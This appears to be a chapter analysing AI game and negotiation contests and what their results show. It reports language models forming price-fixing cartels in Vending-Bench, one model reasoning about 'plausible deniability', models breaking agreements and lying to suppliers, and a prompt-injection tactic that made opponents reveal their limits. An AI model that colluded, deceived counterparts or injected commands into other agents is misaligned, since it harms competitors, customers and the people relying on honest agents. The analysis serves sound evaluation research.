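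The formula rewards A for modeling B accurately as well as for misleading B, so a high share does not prove that A deceived B. At the extreme, an opponent with no working model of A automatically gets nothing, and A gets the whole point even if all its offers were straightforward. To measure the two skills separately, the organizers could have each program negotiate against a fixed set of opponent models and compare how accurately those models represent a deceptive program and an open one.

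The programs exchange only offers, which make no factual claims, so a misleading offer is closer to a bluff than to a lie. Because developers built the programs to mislead, the contest is not evidence of the programs' own dispositions.

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) reports that the season ended in August. Its frozen leaderboard, which is separate from the final standings, covers 25,600 negotiations. ChangAgent leads with 5,154 points, compared with 1,245 for the organizers' default agent. The leaderboard gives only one total per agent, so readers can't tell how much of a score came from good deals and how much from good concealment.

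Another ANAC league matches agents with people. ANAC's *HAN* (2026) names separate winners for the advantage an agent gained and for how people rated the experience. Readers who look at both lists can spot an agent that got good terms in a way its partners disliked.

### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest contest between negotiating language models, run by researchers at MIT. Each of the 253 participants, who came from more than 50 countries, wrote a prompt telling a model how to negotiate. Models using these prompts then played a round robin of about 120,000 negotiations. Every negotiation used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, so differences in results came from the prompts and from chance.

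The agents bargained in three scenarios. In the sale of a chair, they negotiated only the price, so a better price for one side was worse for the other. The negotiations between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate covered several issues, and both sides could gain if each gave way on the issues it cared about less. Participants had practiced on the landlord scenario but had not seen the other two. The organizers judged agents on their own gains, the joint gains, how satisfied the other agent was, and how quickly they reached a deal.

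Vaccaro and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and focus on self-interest). They compared these scores with the results. The table shows the effects in the multi-issue scenarios.

| | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a deal | Higher | No significant effect |
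| Own points when there was a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Joint points when there was a deal | No significant effect | Lower |
| Own points over all negotiations | Higher | No significant effect |
| Other agent's satisfaction | Higher | No significant effect |

Warm agents resembled the flexible bargainer in the example with books and hats. They got less from each deal but made up for it by closing more deals. In the chair sale, warm agents also reached more deals and left the other agent more satisfied, but Vaccaro and colleagues don't report that they earned more overall.

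The results show an association with warmth but do not establish that warmth had an effect. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects, and the analysis accounted only for warmth and dominance. A stronger test would add friendly wording to a random half of the prompts. GPT-4o mini may also be unusually responsive to friendliness. The same model kept cooperating in prisoner's dilemma tournaments when defecting would have earned it more.

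Vaccaro and colleagues compare warmth with the "niceness" that Axelrod found in successful prisoner's dilemma programs. The comparison is loose, because Axelrod's term described a program's moves, while warmth here describes the agent's instructions. An agent can sound friendly and still concede nothing of value. Warmth and dominance did not interact significantly in the data, so there is no evidence that combining them cancels the benefit of either.

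### Manipulating the other agent

The prompt that won the most value for its own side, "Inject+Voss", used a method with no counterpart in negotiation between people. It instructed the agent to hide commands in its messages, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. GPT-4o mini often followed these commands as if they came from its own user and revealed what it would be willing to offer. The agent then answered any worse offer by asking how it was supposed to accept that, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

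Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its opponent's messages as the same kind of text. It is not a bluff, because it does not misrepresent the sender's position, and it need not involve a lie. A person devised the attack, so its success is mainly evidence about the receiving agents' weakness, not about GPT-4o mini's own tendencies.

The tactic put Inject+Voss in the bottom 4% of the field for other agents' satisfaction. The overall ranking combined that measure with an agent's own gains, so the prompt did not win. It would have won if the organizers had counted only the agent's own gains.

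The best prompt across the combined measures told the agent to prepare before the first offer by reasoning through its goals, the value of each issue, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. It also included safeguards to keep opponents from extracting this analysis. The agent using this prompt reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gains, the 93rd for its own gains and the 97th for its partners' satisfaction. These figures suggest that an agent can serve both its own interests and the partnership if it is good enough at finding trades and can protect its private information.

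Satisfaction scores from language models were somewhat related to human reactions. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and people's ratings correlated moderately with those from other agents (r = 0.54).

Newer models need less guidance in the prompt. *PieArena* (2026) tested language models on cases from business-school negotiation courses and found that several matched or outperformed top students.

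### Bargaining on Game Arena

Game Arena's Bargaining follows the same basic rules, with a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Plomecka and colleagues write that each player proposes what it wants to keep and can send chat messages. Proposing first gives a small advantage, which swapping seats evens out.

Games are short, with about four turns per player, and cost around 56 cents each. This made it possible to run 28,326 episodes among 39 models, almost as many as in poker, at a small fraction of the price.

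| Model | Bargaining rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 317 | 303 to 331 |
| GPT-5.5 | 274 | 266 to 282 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 252 | 243 to 263 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 246 | 235 to 256 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 244 | 234 to 254 |

The top two models are clearly separated from the rest, but the next three are not separated from one another. In Bargaining, 317 points separate first place from last, compared with 1,648 in chess, so the weakest model should still score about 14% against the strongest.

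It is harder to tell what the leading models are good at. Because the leaderboard counts only wins, draws and losses, it may even rank a player above one that earns more points. In the example, if a failed negotiation counts as a draw because both sides get zero, the tough player wins 9–4 in half of its games and draws the rest, for a score of 75%. The flexible player draws every game, either 8–8 or 0–0, and scores 50%. Against the same opponents, the tough player would be rated 191 points higher, even though it earns 4.5 points a game and the flexible player earns 7.2.

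The real leaders may not be tough in this way, since a model can also win by working out what the opponent values, and the ranking does not distinguish between the two explanations. Draws are also ambiguous, so the 12 between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been fair deals or failures to agree. Publishing each model's deal rate, average points and average joint points would answer both questions.

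A ranking also doesn't show which model someone should choose to bargain for them, because the best choice depends on which model the other side chooses. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat this choice as a separate game and look for its equilibria, much as equilibrium ratings do.

The ranking does not measure honesty. A model might win by saying that hats are worthless to it when they are its most valuable item, by keeping quiet about its valuation, or by telling the truth and spotting a good trade, and the ranking would count each win the same. Plomecka and colleagues report no measure of false statements, but a researcher with the chat logs could make one by comparing every claim about an item's worth with the valuation the software assigned. A false claim would be a lie, while an opening demand for everything would be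 an ordinary bargaining move. Unlike counting broken promises in Diplomacy, this check does not require guessing what a model planned. Because an honest player can still get good deals, lies would also be stronger evidence of a model's disposition here than in Werewolf.

### Cooperating with strangers

Cooperation can mean finding a good trade, but it can also mean working with a partner toward a shared goal, as in Game Arena's Coin Game. Two teams of two collect colored coins on separate boards. Each player has a preferred color, and the team gains from coins in either teammate's color but loses heavily from coins in any other color. Teammates can't exchange messages, so each has to work out their partner's color from the other's moves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked sixth of 39 models in Bargaining but only 35th in the Coin Game, which suggests that the games draw on different skills.

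Coin Game teammates, however, are always copies of one model and may share habits that make them easy to predict. The Melting Pot contest, held at NeurIPS in 2023, tested cooperation with strangers. More than 100 teams trained agents to act in simple grid worlds without language. In one world, Clean Up, players earned points by eating apples, but the apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earned no points. The organizers mixed copies of each submitted agent with background players unfamiliar to the team. The copies were sometimes the majority and sometimes a minority in a group with its own habits.

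An entry's score was the average reward of its own copies. Several entries beat the organizers' baselines, but a high score did not always mean that an agent had cooperated, because the contest rewarded adapting to the other agents, which sometimes meant free riding. If the unfamiliar agents were already cleaning the river, a copy earned most by eating apples and leaving the cleaning to them. If they only ate, the copies had to clean enough themselves to keep the apples growing.

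The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 carried the same design over to language models. *MINDGAMES* counts it among its forerunners. Agents described in words what they wanted to do, and a language model acting as game master narrated what happened. There were five kinds of scenario:

- friends with different favorite pubs try to end up in the same one
- traders haggle over the price of fruit
- village leaders negotiate a common defense
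- workers decide whether to strike over their pay
- contestants on a reality show play a series of small games with conflicting incentives.

Again, the organizers placed the submitted agents among unfamiliar characters and tested them in situations that the teams had not seen. In their 2025 results paper, they reported that the agents fell well short of cooperating reliably. The agents had the most trouble where success depended on persuading others or enforcing a norm. Willingness to cooperate is not enough in such situations. In the strike, for example, a worker who walks out without persuading others to join loses a day's pay and changes nothing.

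The newer GLEE Competition (2026), held in August 2026, added human opponents. Agents played bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games for $6,000 in prizes. According to *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* (2026), participants could run agents against other agents and people or play the games themselves. The leaderboard ranks each account by its best agent, which favors participants who enter several, because the luckiest of ten equally good agents will usually score higher than a single agent of the same quality.

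### Willing, skilled or exploitable

An agent may do poorly in any of these games because it is unwilling to cooperate, because it is willing but unable to find a good arrangement, or because it cooperates with partners who take advantage of it. The books and hats example can illustrate these causes. Suppose A meets two partners. The fair one accepts any division that gives it at least as many points as A gets, and the greedy one insists on both hats and a book, which leaves A with 4 points.

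| Agent A | A's points with the fair partner | A's points with the greedy partner |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling: always demands 9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Willing but unskilled: proposes one of each item and refuses less | 5 | 0 |
| Willing, skilled and firm: proposes the 8–8 division and refuses less | 8 | 0 |
| Willing, skilled and exploitable: proposes the 8–8 division but gives in if pressed | 8 | 4 |

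No single partner distinguishes all four agents. The fair partner distinguishes the first three from one another but not the third from the fourth, while the greedy partner identifies only the agent that gives in. Averaging over both partners would rank that agent first.

In a single game, that ranking is reasonable, because 4 points are better than none. Giving in becomes a disadvantage when the partner remembers it and demands the same next time, or when a fair partner learns that greed works. The MIT competition used single encounters, and ANAC forbids programs to store anything between negotiations, so agents in both contests could give in without getting a reputation for it. Repeated matches between the same agents, with memory, would show whether an agent is cooperative or just easy to push around.

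## Collusion between entrants

An agent that keeps giving in to a greedy partner may be exploitable, or, if the same person entered both agents, it may be giving up points deliberately so that the other wins. The evidence such collusion provides about the agents depends on who arranged it.

| Who arranges the coordination | Examples | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| The authors of the programs | Prisoner's dilemma teams, chip dumping in poker, rating farming | The authors and the contest's rules |
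| The rules of the game | Werewolves, the evil team in Blood on the Clocktower, Coin Game partners | The agents' skill at teamwork |
| The agents themselves | Price agreements between competing sellers | Possibly the agents' own tendencies |

Teammates who coordinate because the rules put them on the same side are not colluding, since nobody expects them to compete with each other.

### The 2004 prisoner's dilemma competition

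In 2004, organizers reran Axelrod's tournament to mark 20 years since his book on the original contests. This time, researchers could enter more than one program, and one league added noise. A team from the University of Southampton took advantage of the new entry rule by submitting many programs.

Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe their team of programs in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each one opened every match with a fixed sequence that served as a password. Ordinary members used one password and the leader used another. How a program played the rest of the match depended on whom it recognized.

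- Two ordinary members cooperated with each other.
- An ordinary member cooperated with its leader while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member none.
- An ordinary member defected against everyone else.
- A leader facing an outsider cooperated twice and then played tit-for-tat.

Accounts differ on how many programs Southampton entered. *New Tack Wins Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives 60, but Rogers and colleagues report four teams of 28, or 112. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, also count 112, just over half of the 223 entries. They competed against Southampton, and they print the results of the league without noise.

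| Place | Program | Entered by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM | Organizers | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Slany and Kienreich | 100,604 |

The winner finished 16% ahead of GRIM, a standard program that cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects. Rogers and colleagues give their margin as 13%, probably for the league with noise, which they also won.

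The team was open about its method. The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), describes the entry as a way for agents to "collude". The organizers had invited multiple entries, so the team broke no rule. The programs carried out a plan that the team had written, so they did not choose to sacrifice themselves.

### How many accomplices a winner needs

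Suppose a share f of an entry's opponents feeds it 5 points a round. If it and everyone else defect against each other, it averages

5f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 4f.

This beats 3, the score for mutual cooperation, only when f is more than one half. If the entry instead cooperates with the others and they cooperate back, it averages

5f + 3(1 − f) = 3 + 2f,

which beats 3 with any accomplices at all. This is why it made sense for Southampton's leaders to play tit-for-tat against outsiders.

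But the leader can overtake its rivals without averaging 3, because the accomplices also defect against them. An outsider that cooperates with all the other outsiders and gets 1 point a round from each accomplice averages about 3 − 2f. A leader that defects against outsiders therefore overtakes them when 1 + 4f exceeds 3 − 2f, or once f passes one third.

| Accomplices' share of the field | Leader who defects against outsiders | Leader who cooperates with outsiders | Outsider |
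|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 33% | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The actual scores were closer together. If matches averaged 200 rounds, as Slany and Kienreich assume, StarSN scored about 2.6 points a round and GRIM about 2.3. Many outsiders did not cooperate, and Slany and Kienreich were unsure whether all 112 programs worked as one group. The winner scored less per round than each of two programs would by cooperating with each other throughout. It came first partly because the team had lowered other programs' scores.

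*An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) lists the competition's source code as unavailable. Researchers therefore can't rerun the competition with the Southampton programs removed, though they could rerun Axelrod's second tournament with entries removed.

### Why teams are hard to keep out

If noise reverses each move with a 10% chance, a seven-move password arrives intact only 48% of the time. Rogers and colleagues therefore used error-correcting codes to choose passwords different enough from one another that a program can recognize one despite a mistake. A seven-move password that tolerates one wrong move is recognized 85% of the time.

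Noise even helped small teams. Outsiders who retaliate keep losing points to accidental defections, while teammates who have recognized each other ignore such defections. In simulations against 18 standard programs, a team of two never won without noise but won 48% of tournaments with 10% noise, and a team of five won 96%.

One proposed remedy was to repeatedly remove the lowest-scoring program and replay the tournament until one program remained. Accomplices that sacrifice points should then drop out early. This worked moderately well without noise, but in the noisy simulations the accomplices in larger teams finished directly behind their leader, because they gained more from one another than they gave away. According to Rogers and colleagues, teams of three or more win every time when organizers of such a contest remove programs by cumulative score.

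For the 2005 competition, the organizers limited each institution to 20 entries. More researchers responded by entering teams of programs, and three of the top four programs in the league without noise belonged to different teams. Slany and Kienreich's "Godfather", supported by 20 "Hitmen", won that league. Southampton won the noisy league again, by 5%.

A limit on entries also depends on knowing who submitted each program. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich entered two cooperating programs under the invented name Constantin Ionescu, apparently without the organizers noticing. They also submitted more than 10,000 copies of another program, but the organizers accepted only one. Slany and Kienreich calculate that 10,000 extra accomplices would have given their leader about 10 million points, compared with 2.1 million for StarSN.

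Another 2005 league allowed only one program per team. Slany and Kienreich came second and at first suspected the winner, APavlov, of having help. Two of the lowest-scoring programs kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected, but did not do so with tit-for-tat. But Slany and Kienreich knew their own entry had no accomplices, and they found that the same two programs seemed to favor it too. APavlov and their entry used similar methods to recover from mutual defection, and these methods had apparently triggered a weakness in the two programs by accident. A record of moves can therefore look like collusion when nobody arranged anything. Slany and Kienreich also argue that no general procedure can decide, for every possible set of programs, whether they are colluding.

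Organizers can at least measure how much a program's score depended on each of the other participants. *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) recalculated the 2005 averages with each participant's programs removed in turn. If a winner falls sharply when one participant's entries are removed, those entries deserve a closer look. But an accidental weakness like the one that helped APavlov could produce the same fall.

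### Chip dumping, soft play and rating farming

In poker, *chip dumping* means deliberately losing chips to a partner, for example by making a large bet and then folding when the partner raises. Partners who avoid betting strongly against each other are engaging in *soft play*. Soft play matters most in knockout events with three or more players, where it can keep a partner in the game at the others' expense. Rules for human tournaments commonly penalize soft play and disqualify players for chip dumping, although someone has to judge whether a weak play was intentional.

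Chip dumping can distort a round robin even though a heads-up match has no third player to harm. Suppose program B beats program A by 10 chips, and a third program, D, which belongs to A's author, loses 10 chips to B and deliberately loses 100 to A.

| | Total with all three programs | Total without D |
|---|---|---|
| A | −10 + 100 = +90 | −10 |
| B | +10 + 10 = +20 | +10 |
| D | −100 − 10 = −110 | |

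A wins if the organizers add up all the chips, as the Annual Computer Poker Competition did under its total-bankroll rule. Under instant runoff, D drops out first because it lost the most, and B wins. Removing the biggest loser works better here than in the noisy prisoner's dilemma because poker is zero-sum. An accomplice loses every chip it gives away, and two accomplices cannot both recover their losses by helping each other.

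The competition also had a three-player event, in which soft play was possible. IEEE Spectrum reports that Alberta's Hyperborean won it under both rules in 2012. This suggests that Hyperborean did not win because of chips from a heavily losing program, but the result doesn't rule out soft play between two strong entrants. To test for that, researchers would need to check whether a program raised one opponent less often than it raised others when holding similar cards. The same check would work for PokerBattle.ai, where nine language models shared tables.

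On a rating ladder, an author can enter accounts that lose on purpose to the author's main agent, a practice called *rating farming*. Under the Elo formula with K = 20, beating an account rated 100 points lower earns about 7 points, but beating one rated 400 points lower earns less than 2. Because the losing accounts' ratings fall, beating them soon earns little, and the author has to keep adding new ones.

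Teams in the MindGames contest averaged about 12 agents each, so an agent had many possible accomplices. *MINDGAMES* reports that the organizers reset all ratings before the final stage, in which each agent had to play at least 50 games of Secret Mafia or 30 of each other game in its track. The organizers present the two stages as a way to separate experimentation from evaluation, but the reset also removes any points that an agent gained with help from accomplices on the open ladder. It would not stop two finalists from the same team from helping each other. The contest's fixed set of reference opponents would prevent this, because a new agent plays them on a fixed schedule and its author cannot add accomplices.

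### Price agreements between vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, language models have arranged coordination themselves, whereas people planned it for the prisoner's dilemma teams. Each model runs its own vending machine at a shared location for a simulated year, buys stock from suppliers, and can email its competitors.

In the single-player version of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500. The prompt tells the model to maximize its profits and says it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year. The arena's description says that competing agents may collaborate and trade if they choose, but that each is scored individually.

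In an early 2026 contest, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 organized a cartel, an agreement among sellers to keep prices up. Inc. also reports that in a message to another competitor, Opus 4.6 cited its arrangement with GPT-5.2, which used the pseudonym "Owen Johnson". Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

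Later contests gave different results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) give counts of games.

| Models in the arena | Games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed them; Opus 4.8 accepted some and GPT-5.5 none |
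| Claude Opus 5 and competitors | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None; Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times |

In one game, Fable 5's reasoning ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same game, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". This reasoning shows that the model recognized what it was doing. It is much clearer evidence than a sequence of moves in the prisoner's dilemma, because the model named the conduct as well as engaging in it.

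In other business simulations run by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. The difference in email volume does not fully explain the gap, because Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails.

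The entrant that proposed the best-documented agreement also broke it. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed under human pseudonyms. Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (in Ukrainian) that they knew their competitors were AI models but not which ones. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, promised that everyone would sell out at a profit, and cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

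A simple model shows the temptation. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always at the lowest price, and split their purchases equally if prices are tied.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each competitor's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |

Sol could almost triple its profit until the others responded. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it to the simulated management, saying Sol's conduct was competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to management and asked it to penalize or disqualify Opus. The management address always sent the same noncommittal reply.

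Sol broke a promise, and it also lied if it was already planning the price cut when it made the proposal. The speed of the cut suggests that it was, and its private reasoning could confirm whether that is true. TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Comparing how often the models broke their agreements would also require knowing how many each one made.

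The arena comes closer to testing disposition than a game of Werewolf does, because a model can earn money without colluding. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games without joining a cartel. But the prompt rewards only profit, so a model that fixes prices under these instructions may not do so when the prompt also tells it to obey competition law. Whether a cartel forms also depends on the other entrants. Opus 4.8 accepted proposals from Fable 5 but made none itself, so researchers should count proposals and acceptances separately.

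Models that showed restraint about cartels were not necessarily honest in other dealings. All three models in the last contest deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for sodas, when Opus was paying $1.35.

Agents have also fixed prices outside the vending simulation. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated market in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. The prompt did not mention collusion, but it told the agents to maximize profit and described their role as a pure execution algorithm. One agent proposed setting every asking price at 63 and warned against undercutting. As in the vending simulation, the agents coordinated openly in messages, so their collusion is far easier to identify than collusion that relies on a password hidden in moves.

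### A voting rule that exposes coordination

A group can sometimes make hidden coordination visible by agreeing on a rule beforehand. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) analyzes this for *The Traitors*, a television game similar to Werewolf. A minority of Traitors hides among the Faithful, and the players vote to banish suspects. The rules make the Traitors a team, so their coordination is legitimate, but the Faithful still want to keep it from deciding the vote.

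If the Faithful have no useful information, they may as well vote at random. The Traitors can then agree to vote for the same Faithful player, and nobody can distinguish their votes from random ones.

Suppose there are five players, two of them Traitors. Everyone must vote for someone else, and a random draw settles ties. If all five voted at random, the group would banish a Traitor 40% of the time. If the Traitors instead put both their votes on one Faithful player, that player starts with two votes. A Traitor leaves only by matching or exceeding that player's total. Of the 64 equally likely combinations of votes by the three Faithful players, two give one Traitor all three votes and 14 produce a tie between a Traitor and the target. The chance of banishing a Traitor is therefore

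(2 + 14 × ½) / 64 = 9/64, or about 14%.

*The Vote-Left Equilibrium* proposes that all players agree to vote for the person on their left, a rule that works without anyone having to detect a lie. Everyone then receives one vote, so a draw decides who is banished, and the chance of banishing a Traitor returns to 40%. A Traitor who votes for anyone else can change the result, but immediately reveals that they broke the agreement.

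A random voting rule is less useful when the Faithful have learned something. In AI Werewolf games, the Seer's information and the players' contradictions can make an informed vote better than a random one. The players also have to accept the rule, and the analysis does not settle whether they would.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a language model can coordinate without any agreement, and without knowing that they are playing a copy, because they tend to reason alike. Suppose the two friends who want to meet at either a station or a museum are copies of a model that chooses the station 80% of the time. If they choose independently, they will meet with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, compared with 50% for two players who choose at random.

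Thinking alike can also prevent cooperation. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's prisoner's dilemma tournament with very short matches, Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely cooperated, so its copies mostly defected against one another and earned 1 point a round, when mutual cooperation would have earned them 3 each.

Researchers could separate similarity from favoritism by varying what a model is told about its partner independently of who the partner is. Each model would play some games against a copy of itself and some against a different model, with a prompt that labels the partner truthfully or falsely. A third program would need to reword the messages so that writing style did not reveal the partner's identity.

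| Actual partner | Label in the prompt | Cooperation if copies only think alike | Cooperation if a model favors its copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Copy | Same as with the other label | High |
| Copy | Different model | Same as with the other label | Lower |
| Different model | Copy | Same as with the other label | High |
| Different model | Different model | Same as with the other label | Lower |

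A model might cooperate more when told that its partner is a copy for either of two reasons. It might want the copy to do well, or it might reason that the copy will make the same choice, so that cooperating earns each of them 3 points and defecting only 1. Researchers could separate these explanations by running a single round in which the model sees its partner's move before choosing its own, so that it has no need to predict that move. If the model still cooperated more often with a supposed copy than with a supposed stranger who had made the same move, it would be giving up points to help the copy.

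Another warning sign would be one agent repeatedly sacrificing its own score to raise another's. Two copies with the same instructions and history should tend to make the same choice, apart from randomness. If one kept cooperating while the other defected, as Southampton's ordinary members did for their leader, similar reasoning alone would not explain it. Researchers would then look for anything that could have determined which copy was to win, such as a message, a name or a difference in their prompts.

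## How staging a contest for an audience changes what is measured

Few viewers would watch 900,000 hands of poker, so an organizer who wants an audience has to pick a few entrants and games and give people a reason to care who wins. Those choices can change the result, or what viewers conclude from it, as two contests from 2026 show.

Kaggle promoted Game Arena's new poker and Werewolf contests in February with three days of livestreams. Kelly lists the commentators as the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and the poker players Nick Schulman, Doug Polk and Liv Boeree. The program combined the poker knockout with selected games of chess and Werewolf, and closed with a chess match between the two top-ranked chess models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Google made both models and owns Kaggle.

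The other contest was a battle royale, a fight in which the last survivor wins. OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many developers, published the results in June. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) explains that eleven models played 30 games on a map with weapons, cars and a shrinking safe zone that kills anyone left outside it. The models knew one another only by letters and could exchange messages. Between games, each model could edit its notes and a description of its own persona, which the harness added to every later prompt. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, won 13 games. Liang contrasts it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which kept proposing truces, and asks readers which of the two they would want controlling a robot that was running at them.

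### Few games, chosen entrants

Grok won 43% of the games. With only 30 games, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from roughly 27% to 61%. An average entrant would win about 9%, so Grok was almost certainly better than average under these rules.

Win counts are much weaker evidence about the other models. Liang points out that three of them cost $57 in total and never won, but that would be unsurprising even if the ten models other than Grok were equally good. Those ten won 16 games between them (one other game was a draw), so each would have had a 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19% chance of winning none, and about two of the ten would be expected to finish without a win. Sonnet came second with five wins, and the luckiest of ten equal models would do at least that well about one time in six. Kill counts, which range from 7 to 38, separate the models better.

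Even the wide interval for Grok is too narrow, because it assumes the games were independent. The models' notes and personas carried over between games, so a tactic that worked early could shape every later game. The 30 games are in some ways a single run of a learning process. For about the same money, OpenRouter could have run five series of six games, each starting with blank files, to see whether Grok found the same approach every time. Liang does call 30 games "the floor of what's useful".

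Liang left out the most expensive models because including them would have raised the cost from under $500 to about $3,000, so Grok won against mostly mid-priced models.

Short knockouts also exaggerate the winner's superiority, since even a clear favorite often fails to win one, as the chess calculation showed. A playoff can produce a single champion even when the leading players are effectively tied. In *The Better Angels of Our Machines*, a league of 17 games, Claude Fable 5 finished with an Elo rating of 1666 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1665. A one-point lead means an expected score of 50.14%, and it would take nearly half a million games without draws to distinguish that from an even contest. Fable then won a playoff, beating GPT-5.5 in the semifinal and Claude Opus 4.8 in the final, but it didn't play Gemini in either match, so joint first place would have described the evidence better.

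Kaggle's remedy, in chess and again in poker, is to take its official ranking from a separate and much larger round robin.

### Prompts and rules that invite treachery

Betrayal is entertaining, and organizers can prompt agents to do it. The public site *POKER ARENA* lets people write a strategy for a poker bot, then adds its own instructions, including one to use table talk strategically. If a bot then lies about its cards, viewers learn that it can follow the suggestion, but they are likely to overestimate how often it would lie without one.

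In Diplomacy experiments by Duffy and colleagues, more forceful prompt wording alone raised Devstral-Small's wins from three in ten games to nine in ten. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50. The comparison measures aggression, so researchers would need to repeat it with counts of lies and broken promises to learn how much prompts affect deception.

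People respond to framing too. In a 2004 experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, about two thirds of players initially cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma called the Community Game. When the researchers called it the Wall Street Game, about one third did, although the payoffs were the same.

Scoring rules also influence play, and they can change which model ranks highest even when play stays the same. OpenRouter's battle royale awarded 10 points for first place, 7 for second and fewer for lower places, plus 5 for each kill and some smaller bonuses. Grok averaged 13.1 points a game and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 12.2. GPT-5.4 won only two games, but it made up most of the difference with 38 kills to Grok's 30. The table recalculates the averages for other kill rewards, assuming the models would have played the same way.

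| Points per kill | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 (the actual rule) | 13.1 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

With 10 points per kill, GPT-5.4 would have come first. Liang writes that Grok would have dropped to the middle of the field if only kills had counted, but Grok had the second-most kills.

Scoring changes of this kind would not reward Sonnet's truces, because only one player could survive and an alliance earned nothing in itself. OpenRouter could test how much the single-survivor rule mattered by letting two survivors share first place. If Grok then started accepting truces, its earlier refusals would look more like a response to the rewards than a fixed trait.

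The models ranked differently in another combat game, *LLM Skirmish*, where they write code that controls armies. Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 matches, while Grok 4.1 Fast won 39. This suggests that Grok has no general advantage in games about fighting. It doesn't contradict OpenRouter's result, because *LLM Skirmish* tests programming and the battle royale used a different Claude model.

An organizer can separate a model's habits from the effects of its instructions by running the same entrants with a neutral prompt, a prompt that invites deception and a prompt that asks for honesty. Comparing the three results is often more informative than looking at any one alone.

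### Characters and chatter

Liang attributes the contrast between Grok and Claude to their training, saying that Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful and cooperative while xAI gave Grok fewer restraints. Liang calls the resulting handicap an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses because its developer trained it to be careful and helpful.

Sonnet behaved differently. In one game it proposed teaming up four times in the first 50 turns and told everyone where a sniper was. However, there is only weak evidence that this lowered its score. Liang cites Sonnet's seven games without a kill and its eight deaths in the zone, but Grok died in the zone 15 times, more than any other model. Sonnet also had the second-most wins and the fourth-most kills. In one of the games it won, it had asked for help and received no answer.

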